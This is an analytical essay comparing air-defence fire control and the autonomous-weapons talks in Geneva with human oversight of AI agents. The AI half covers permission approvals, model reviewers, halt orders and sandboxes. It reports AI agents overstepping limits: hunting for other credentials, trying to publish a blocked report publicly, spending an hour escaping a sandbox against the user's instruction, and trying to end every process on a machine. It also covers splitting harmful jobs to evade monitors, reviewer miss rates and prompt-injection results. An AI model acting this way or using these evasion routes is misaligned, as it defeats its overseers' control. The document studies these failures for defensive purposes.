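A lone TELAR crew does the last task very well, because the radar locks on to one aircraft. The crew can gather some information, such as speed and height, and can assess its reliability if their training covered the weaknesses of the IFF. But they often cannot decide whether a large aircraft flying straight and level is civil or military. In central mode, the command post's crew can make that judgement if they have flight data or time to ask for them.

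Automatic mode raises a problem of timing. Suppose a commander switches it on at 14:00 and an aircraft enters the sector at 14:20. At 14:00 the commander can check the software's criteria and the flight schedule, but cannot verify an aircraft that has not yet appeared. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that operators must complete verification before they launch an autonomous weapon. He argues that they cannot, because the duty to verify concerns the actual object under attack and lasts until someone or something has identified it. On his account, the machine does some of the verification.

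Diplomats in Geneva have faced the same difficulty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects its target. For air defence, a reasonable answer would depend on the airspace. If the authorities have closed it and confirmed that every airliner has left, commanders have already done most of the checking on any aircraft that appears. If an air route is still open overhead, a commander who switches on automatic mode has checked almost nothing about the next aircraft to arrive.

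Whether a step is "feasible" also depends on who must take it. A crew with no radio contact may do everything it can and still be wrong. Its superiors have more options, such as providing flight data or sending the launcher elsewhere. The European Court took this view of MH17 when it found it unlawful to deploy a lone TELAR without other means of identification.

### How the Geneva text words human control

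States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement, and the requirement for human control changed several times.

The early draft of July 2024 described autonomous weapons broadly, also covering those that needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 welcomed the phrase because it closed a loophole for systems whose operators merely press a button. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft contained a prohibition on using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

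In the December 2025 draft, the prohibition had become a general requirement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States "should" ensure this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the system in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. The GGE on LAWS described the draft as provisional, with no part agreed until the whole was agreed.

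Human Rights Watch objected to the change. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), it asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and cared less about the exact term. It argued that a duty to ensure control does not clearly make a weapon illegal when control is impossible.

Delegates changed the wording again in the final session, replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment" in paragraph 36 of the group's report. In the new order, "human" can be read as describing only the judgement, so a machine might supply the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) therefore wanted "human" attached to both words. Greece's delegate preferred the older wording but accepted the new one, saying that the text makes clear that humans exercise the control (unofficial United Nations transcript).

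The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Beforehand, according to another unofficial United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. If other governments read the paragraph the same way, it adds little to the existing duty to verify targets. But the measures in the draft are more specific than that duty, and a later agreement could make them binding.

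The ICRC also regretted that the version sent to the final session no longer limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, as earlier drafts had, and it wanted the limit restored. The limit would make a real difference to a launcher in automatic mode, since its commander could not authorise attacks on whatever happened to be in a sector. It would help less with identification. A military transport aircraft is a military objective by nature, but the launcher cannot apply the limit if its radar can't distinguish that aircraft from an airliner.

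### The review conference of November 2026

Campaigners hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, would order negotiations on a treaty. Human Rights Watch considered the September report incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding agreement.

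Instead of that mandate, the conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. States will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

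The United States and Russia were the most important opponents of a treaty mandate. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, while American delegates looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

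The positions of other states are less clear. Bot Mutiny lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to accept one. Both may be true of some governments, if they would accept a binding text at the end of the process but did not want to commit in advance. Turkey's opposition is better documented, because its delegate said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

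Support for a treaty was broad but not universal. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Jurist makes the weaker claim that the same 98 supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The exact number made no difference under the consensus rule, since a single objection could block the mandate.

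Thöni called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. It commits states to work on a text, which is more than they had agreed before, but it creates no new obligation for anyone operating a launcher. Until states agree on something stronger, the ordinary law of war governs a lone TELAR or a Patriot in automatic mode.

### Would existing air-defence systems be covered?

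Paragraph 25 of the September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, when no human operator intervenes. Read literally, this description includes some air-defence systems that have been in service for decades.

Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do. Before the report's adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, recorded the understanding that a system's main function and the purpose of its design are irrelevant. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on those criteria. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a system from the description by calling it defensive.

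The Patriot fits the description, because its automatic mode can attack aircraft with people in them. Since the description covers what a weapon can do, a Patriot would apparently fit it even when its crew uses semi-automatic mode and approves every launch. That need not be a problem for its users, because the report doesn't ban autonomous weapons in general, and a crew that examines each target before approving an attack should easily satisfy the paragraph on control.

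It is less clear that the words about loss of life cover a system that can hit only rockets or missiles, because destroying one normally kills nobody. Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and more than 20 countries besides the US have adopted it. Sari observes that such systems have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. The words would seem to cover a system that can also shoot down an aircraft with people in it, even if its crew rarely uses it that way.

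A system may still fit the description even if people set its limits in advance. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have identified, from a category within which the machine picks the targets. If a crew identifies six approaching bombers and lets the computer decide which missile goes to which bomber, the crew has selected a specific group. If it authorises attacks on all ballistic missiles, or on every aircraft that fails to answer IFF in a sector, it has only named a category, and the computer still selects the targets.

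The phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" in earlier drafts, raises another difficulty for networked systems like the Buk. Article 36 (2025) had warned that the related phrase "integrated combination" might suggest that everything had to be in one physical unit. The chair maintained that "operating together" means essentially the same as "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari disagrees, giving the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, although the battery can fire without the data.

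A Buk battery's search radar is in a similar position, because a TELAR can fire without it. The radar might have been outside the weapon system under the old wording, but under the new wording an automatic TELAR might form one system with the search radar, the command post and even a distant station, for as long as they work together. Sari points out that such supporting equipment might then need a legal review as part of a weapon. An advantage of the wider description is that reviewers would have to consider what the launcher can identify when the other parts are missing.

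Paragraph 25 covers the Buk only if it can select a target and fire without its crew. If an operator always has to pick the aircraft and order the launch, as Aviation Week describes, the paragraph does not cover the Buk in either central or autonomy mode. If the Buk also has a fully automatic mode, it is covered in both. States have left room to change this, since paragraph 25 is without prejudice to future understandings and the December draft expressly mentioned excluding certain types of system.

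If the Buk has no automatic launch mode, a treaty based on this description would therefore not have applied to the shooting down of MH17. Even the abandoned phrase about nominal human input would probably not have applied, because the crew did much more than press a button when told. A rule against such attacks would have to cover crewed launchers too, and forbid commanders to deploy them near civil air traffic without a reliable way to recognise it.

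## Do approval systems for AI agents work like a command post?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps with limited human input. A coding agent, for instance, can read a company's files, rewrite a program, run it and delete data. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so people who run groups of agents have to settle which actions need permission and who gives it. Most use one or more of these arrangements:

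| Arrangement | Who approves an action | Nearest equivalent in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | A person, each time an agent wants to do something consequential | Central mode |
| Limited permissions | Nobody at the time, if the action stays within limits that a person set beforehand | Release authority delegated to a launcher's crew |
| Supervising model | Another AI model, which assigns or checks the work and passes exceptions to a person | A command post with software in place of its crew |

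*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of limited permissions, in which an owner lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The owner can revoke the permission before it expires if the agent misbehaves. The agent can still make bad trades within the limit.

Limits on AI agents matter more as the agents get more access. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI company Anthropic, the company now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier.

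Software can enforce some limits that a launcher's crew would only be ordered to respect. Withholding a database password from an agent works like a physical lock, because the agent can't delete anything in the database unless it finds another way in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit an access error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

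### A worked example

Suppose six agents are updating an online shop's software, and one plans to delete 200,000 old orders from a database called "shop-test" to free up space. The name suggests a practice copy, but an engineer began using it for real orders last month.

With step-by-step approval, the agent shows a person the command and waits. The person reads "shop-test", takes it for the practice copy and approves. Reading the command more carefully would not help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

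The shop might limit agents' permissions so that they can delete anything in a test database and nothing in a live one. If the software tells the two apart by name, the limit fails when a live database is named as a test one, just as a sector limit fails on a misaligned launcher. A limit of 1,000 deletions an hour would work better because it doesn't depend on the name.

A supervising model that receives only the command would probably make the same mistake as the person. If it could also read the database, it might detect that an order had arrived a minute earlier, block the deletion and alert someone. Giving it this access is like giving a command post flight data that its launchers don't have.

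The shop also has a remedy that an air-defence unit lacks. If it keeps backups, it can restore the orders.

### How closely people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. The company's other article on auto mode puts the figure at 93 per cent. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if only 3 per cent were bad, so neither figure proves carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. This suggests that people read a plan more closely than yet another command, though some users may just want the work done differently.

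A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and one permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had none of their own data at stake, so developers protecting their own work might check requests more carefully.

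People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

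The people with standing rules stopped the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action. Yan's counts imply that they stopped roughly 40 per cent of it, compared with 60 per cent for step-by-step approval. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The experiment provides little evidence about firm limits because few participants set any.

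The gap between 60 per cent and 13.6 per cent is probably due largely to differences in the design of the two experiments. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study deserved refusal, and participants had just practised on examples. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Bad requests are presumably rare in ordinary work too, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a long working day.

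Developers who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users are more likely both to hear about incidents and to tire of approval requests. The sample was not representative, since the researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform.

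*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't reveal what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Feaver's paradox of control seems to apply to software too. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

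Some users who stop approving each step still pay attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene. That can work for a 40-minute task, but it leaves no time to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

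### When a model does the approving

Claude Code's auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as reading files and editing those in the current project. A model checks the rest in two stages. First, a fast filter picks out suspicious actions, leaning towards blocking. The model then examines those actions more carefully.

In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this system blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though the sample is small and the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

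Auto mode passes the decision back to a person after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. The coding company Cursor has a similar system and says that it interrupts the user at least once in about 7 per cent of conversations.

The argument for filtering requests is that human attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. At 30 seconds each, 500 requests take more than four hours, while five take two and a half minutes. But if the filter allows a dangerous action, the reviewer never sees it.

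Asking a person to check every command as well might not help much. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of these (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Apparently, the dangerous commands that auto mode missed were often hard for people to spot too. Using both checks would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

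### One lead agent and 999 helpers

A supervising model can also assign work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes two projects at Anthropic to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first, published in September 2026, one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. In the second, a lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and they finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. A person would have needed five and a half hours to give each agent 20 seconds of attention.

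Several safeguards took the place of a human supervisor. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. A model checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. The proof language, Lean, checked every step of the mathematics, so a false proof would have failed even if the lead agent had managed the work badly.

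An air-defence battery has nothing like Lean to establish whether an aircraft is hostile. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can coordinate many agents, but weaker evidence that it can judge uncertain cases. The agents also had a head start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project.

The programmer Steve Yegge uses a similar hierarchy for work that is harder to check. In *Fences, not Sandboxes* (2026), he describes building a video game with 50 to 60 agents that report to 18 long-running AI "officers", each heading a department. This is an enthusiast's account of one project, and it doesn't measure how many mistakes the officers catch.

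A lead agent may have less information than its position suggests. In a research system built by Anthropic, helper agents search separately and condense their findings for the lead. This saves time, but the summaries can leave out an important detail.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts scattered among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This supports the idea behind a command post, but only if the supervisor gets the helpers' evidence as well as their conclusions.

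Orders passed down a chain are also harder to check. A helper receives the lead agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so, in Anthropic's words, "tasks look fully authorized". Auto mode therefore checks tasks when the lead agent hands them over, while it can still compare them with what the user asked for.

A harmful job can also escape notice if someone splits it into harmless-looking parts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that this tactic defeated Anthropic's monitoring in the GTG-1002 incident. A supervisor who approves each part separately may never see that together they do harm.

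### Ideas from human organisations

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, draws on management and aviation for ways to organise AI agents. It applies span of control, the number of subordinates one supervisor can oversee effectively, to both human and AI supervisors. The paper doesn't give a number, because the right one depends on the task, how serious mistakes would be and how reliable the agents are.

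In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a gap in rank or experience that discourages people from speaking up, as may have happened to the captain of USS Sides. An agent trained to follow instructions may likewise fail to object to a bad order. Even if it objects, it may be unable to stop the work, a problem that *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) raises about AI critics in research teams.

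A third borrowed idea is the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can spread if each agent passes it on without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should question ambiguous requests, and that people should have to give reasons before approving unusual ones. They warn that doing this too often would tire people out.

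Their proposals on permissions are more concrete. An agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the access that part requires. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since an agent has no money of its own, its owner or an insurer would presumably pay. The researchers have not tested these proposals.

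Other researchers have published scales of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, an approver steps in only when the agent needs a decision, and an observer mostly watches.

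The names are easy to confuse with those on other scales. Feng and colleagues call the person the "consultant" when the agent leads the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists a scale on which the "consultant" is the AI, which gives advice only when a person asks for it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. This fits the TELAR, which can fight alone but normally waits for the command post. However, the "user" in their scale can be another AI. If all 999 helpers in the Fermat project had asked the lead agent before every step, they would have rated low on autonomy even though no person approved anything. A scale for judging human control also has to specify who the approver is.

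### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias.

The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watch list. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. EU lawmakers have postponed the start of the rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

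If the two people each wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm the same 10 out of 1,000. But if 50 of the 1,000 faces look so similar to someone on the list that anybody would confirm them, and each person's overall error rate is still 10 per cent, they will both confirm the same 53 or so. Checking separately stops one person from influencing the other, but it doesn't help when both compare the same misleading photographs.

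The two-person rule doesn't cover ordinary coding agents. A company could still adopt it for actions such as deleting a live database, and it would work best if the second person looked at the database instead of rereading the command.

### Delegating to a person and to a model

When a TELAR is in autonomy mode, another person makes the decision, but when an agent acts without approval, a model makes it. A commander can answer for a launch in court, but an agent can't, so the responsibility falls on the people who built it, set its limits or let it run. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame, and someone who has to approve 500 requests a day could easily end up in that position.

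Copies of a model are also more likely than people to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose six launcher crews each have a 2 per cent chance of misjudging a certain aircraft. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six misjudge it is about one in 16 billion. Six copies of a model with the same information might all respond the same way, in which case the chance is still 2 per cent. Real crews share training and equipment, so their mistakes aren't fully independent either, but identical agents can make very similar choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a project. The company expects more variety in practice, where agents run on different models and have different information.

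A supervising model built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. Using a different model could help, as could giving the supervisor different information. Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its searches. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and Anthropic found that including them made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But without them, the reviewer may not know whether a job the agent wants to cancel belongs to the user. A command post usually benefits from more information, but a supervising model may have to ignore some of it because the text can mislead it.

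An enemy can jam a TELAR's radio but would find it hard to give the crew convincing instructions. An AI agent, however, constantly reads web pages and files, any of which may contain an attacker's hidden commands. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar reviewer.

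A launcher's crew that obeys a refusal holds fire, but an agent that is refused permission usually looks for another way to finish the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that this can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action rather than the method. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

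In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than launchers. Most software work can wait for an answer, and companies can keep backups and test risky changes on a copy first. They can therefore require a person's permission for the few actions that nobody can undo, and waiting for it would do much less harm than it would to a missile battery under attack.

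## What should AI agents do when they lose contact with their supervisor?

When a TELAR's crew loses contact with its command post, it can leave, hold fire and keep trying the radio, fire only at certain targets, or decide for itself. An AI agent that asks for permission and gets no answer has similar choices. An agent that is still in contact can also meet an obstacle, such as a blocked network connection, or receive an order to stop. The agent knows what its supervisor wants when it is ordered to stop, but not when it gets no answer or meets an obstacle, which may be a fault or a deliberate restriction.

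### Four responses to silence

Suppose an agent is copying an online shop's 40,000 customer accounts to a new database overnight. At 2:00 it finds 300 accounts that each have two different addresses, and it asks an engineer, who is asleep until 8:00, which address to keep.

| Response | What the agent does | Main cost | Equivalent for a TELAR's crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the job at once | The accounts are split between two databases | Switching off the radar and leaving |
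| Wait | Saves its place and asks again later | The job is six hours late | Holding fire while trying the radio |
| Continue within fixed limits | Copies the other accounts and deletes nothing | The limits may not fit the problem | Firing only at very fast targets |
| Use its own judgement | Picks 300 addresses and deletes the others | Some parcels go astray, and the right addresses may be gone | Autonomy mode |

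The third response is best here, because most of the work doesn't depend on the answer. By morning the agent has copied 39,700 accounts and the engineer has 300 left to settle.

If the agent can't do anything useful without an answer, it has to wait or decide. Waiting is cheaper when

p × D > c × t

where p is the chance that the agent decides wrongly, D the damage if it does, c the cost of each hour's delay and t the number of hours. Say that the delay costs $50 an hour, or $300 by morning. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of deleting data worth $100,000, the expected damage is $2,000, and it should wait. If a backup limits the damage to $5,000, the expected damage is only $100, and it might as well decide. For a launcher under attack, both sides of the formula can be enormous, since waiting may cost the crew's lives and a mistake may destroy an airliner.

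The weak point of this calculation is p, because the agent has to estimate it. An agent that has mistaken a live database for a practice copy will think the risk is close to zero. A fixed rule against deleting anything without an answer from the supervisor doesn't depend on that estimate, so it is safer for actions that nobody can undo.

Letting agents go ahead after a certain time without an answer treats silence as consent, and it fails when the supervisor is busiest. If 60 agents send requests at once and each request takes 30 seconds to judge, a person can answer only 20 in ten minutes. With a ten-minute limit, the other 40 agents proceed without review. The command centre in Tehran may have been similarly overloaded, though the Tor's operator had no permission to treat its silence as approval.

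### When an agent meets an obstacle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models often stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model for a public competition. Its user told it to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the competition's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions and spent an hour getting past its sandbox, which was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

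OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other competitors had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, several of which set records. Nobody was harmed, but the example shows that an action that looks easy to reverse may not be, because the competitors still knew the method after OpenAI closed the page.

The user and the model stayed connected throughout, but the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and that training them to remember made them behave better. An agent can therefore lose track of what its supervisor wants while still connected, much as a launcher's crew may act on old orders.

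Agents need a way to distinguish faults from restrictions. If a file server is down, trying again in a minute does no harm. If a network blocks all outside connections, somebody probably intended that, and the agent should report that it can't finish. When the agent can't tell which it is, asking usually takes little time or effort.

THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft for the company's own models, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a requirement, a cautious model may abandon work it could have finished properly. In the shop, an agent that is not allowed to delete duplicate accounts could reasonably put them in a separate list, but a very cautious one might treat that as a workaround and stop. A less cautious one might rename the accounts so that the shop's software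 no longer finds them, which has much the same effect as deleting them.

### How a halt order works

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers safeguards for research, internal use and public release. For research, the company has built a central system that tracks its models' jobs and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop a job.

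凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The halt can be delayed because the check uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

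If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns. The agents can't choose their next step without output from the central computers, so they are more like the Kub's launchers, which had no radar, than the Buk's. An agent that ran on its own computer with its own copy of the model would be closer to a TELAR, because cutting the connection would not stop it.

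An attacker could exploit this by disabling Control Room, which would stop all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. The company would lose time and money, but if an enemy disarmed a missile battery in the same way, its crews could die. A lock that stays closed is therefore much easier to justify on research agents than on launchers.

Stopping the model's output may not stop everything it has started. If an agent has launched a program that deletes old files, refusing the agent's next request doesn't end that program. Stopping halfway can also do damage, as with the shop's divided accounts. Engineers can reduce this danger by making each step either finish or leave the data unchanged, as databases commonly do. The agent then has no good reason to ask for more time when told to stop.

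### What 35 seconds means in practice

The number of actions that agents can take before a halt is

A = k × 35 / s

where k is the number of agents and s the seconds between one agent's actions.

| Time between actions | One agent | Six agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17 | 105 | 17,500 |
| 5 seconds | 7 | 42 | 7,000 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 7 | About 1,170 |

A halt order is a poor defence against a single destructive command. Seven actions may be harmless if the agent is reading files, but one action can delete a whole database. Preventing that requires a limit on what the agent can do in the first place.

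In air defence, a 35-second delay is often too long. It is more than four times the Tor's reported minimum reaction time, and the missile that hit MH17 was in the air for only about 32 seconds. In Tehran, with that delay, an order to hold fire sent when the operator classified PS752 as a threat would have arrived eight seconds before the first launch. An order sent when he tried to report the target would have arrived 15 seconds after the launch, two seconds before the apparent detonation.

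For AI agents, the 35 seconds are usually the smallest part of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's timings as of August. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. If both steps took the full time, an agent acting every five seconds could take 720 actions before anyone ordered it to stop, and seven more in the 35 seconds before the order took effect. Cutting the second step to 15 minutes would prevent 180 of these actions, while making the order take effect instantly would prevent only seven.

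A monitoring system can avoid the wait by stopping a job without asking anyone. 凤凰网 says that OpenAI's can do this when the risk is high enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training runs without internet access and that the job stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automation is sensible here because a mistaken pause wastes only some computing time. The Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, fires if nobody intervenes.

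### Trained rules and outside enforcement

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task" (reported by Constantin, 2026, in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement of principles for AI, makes a similar demand for powerful systems and adds that developers must not design them to resist shutdown. These requirements are separate, because a shutdown switch acts on a model from outside, while not resisting shutdown depends on how the model behaves.

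The same division runs through the other rules.

| Rule | Where it operates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown, and fail a task rather than work around the rules | In the model's behaviour | Microsoft's draft |
| Keep to the user's instructions during long jobs | In the model's behaviour | OpenAI trains for it |
| Keep models off the internet during training | Outside the model | In use at OpenAI |
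| Pause a session in which the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction | Outside, but another system has to judge the agent's actions | In use at OpenAI |
| Refuse output to a job after a halt order | Outside the model | In use at OpenAI for frontier research |
| Let an authorised person stop any model | Outside the model | Nadella's proposal |

A rule trained into a model resembles a procedural hold on a launcher, and outside enforcement resembles a physical lock. The trained rule needs no connection to anyone and can apply in situations nobody foresaw, but developers can't be sure that a model will always follow it. The Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would obey it.

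Nadella (2026) argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that controls should be placed outside the model. He compares an AI model to a trusted employee, who may make a mistake or come under an attacker's influence without any bad intent. He also cites a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms that limit it. Control Room's permission check appears to follow this principle, because the agent has no part in deciding whether its job may continue.

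Outside controls can still fail. The sandbox in OpenAI's competition test was one, and the model got past it after an hour. Suppose that each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. An agent that gives up after one attempt gets through 1 per cent of the time. An agent that makes 100 attempts gets through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

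The same barrier is therefore much stronger against an agent that stops when it meets a restriction. This is the best reason to train agents to accept obstacles even when engineers have built barriers. Developers also shouldn't estimate the two safeguards' failure rates separately and multiply them, because an agent whose training has failed is the most likely to keep testing the barrier.

After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI suspended access, improved the model's training and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of its actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to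 end every process it had permission to end on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. The test was also imperfect because a model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay.

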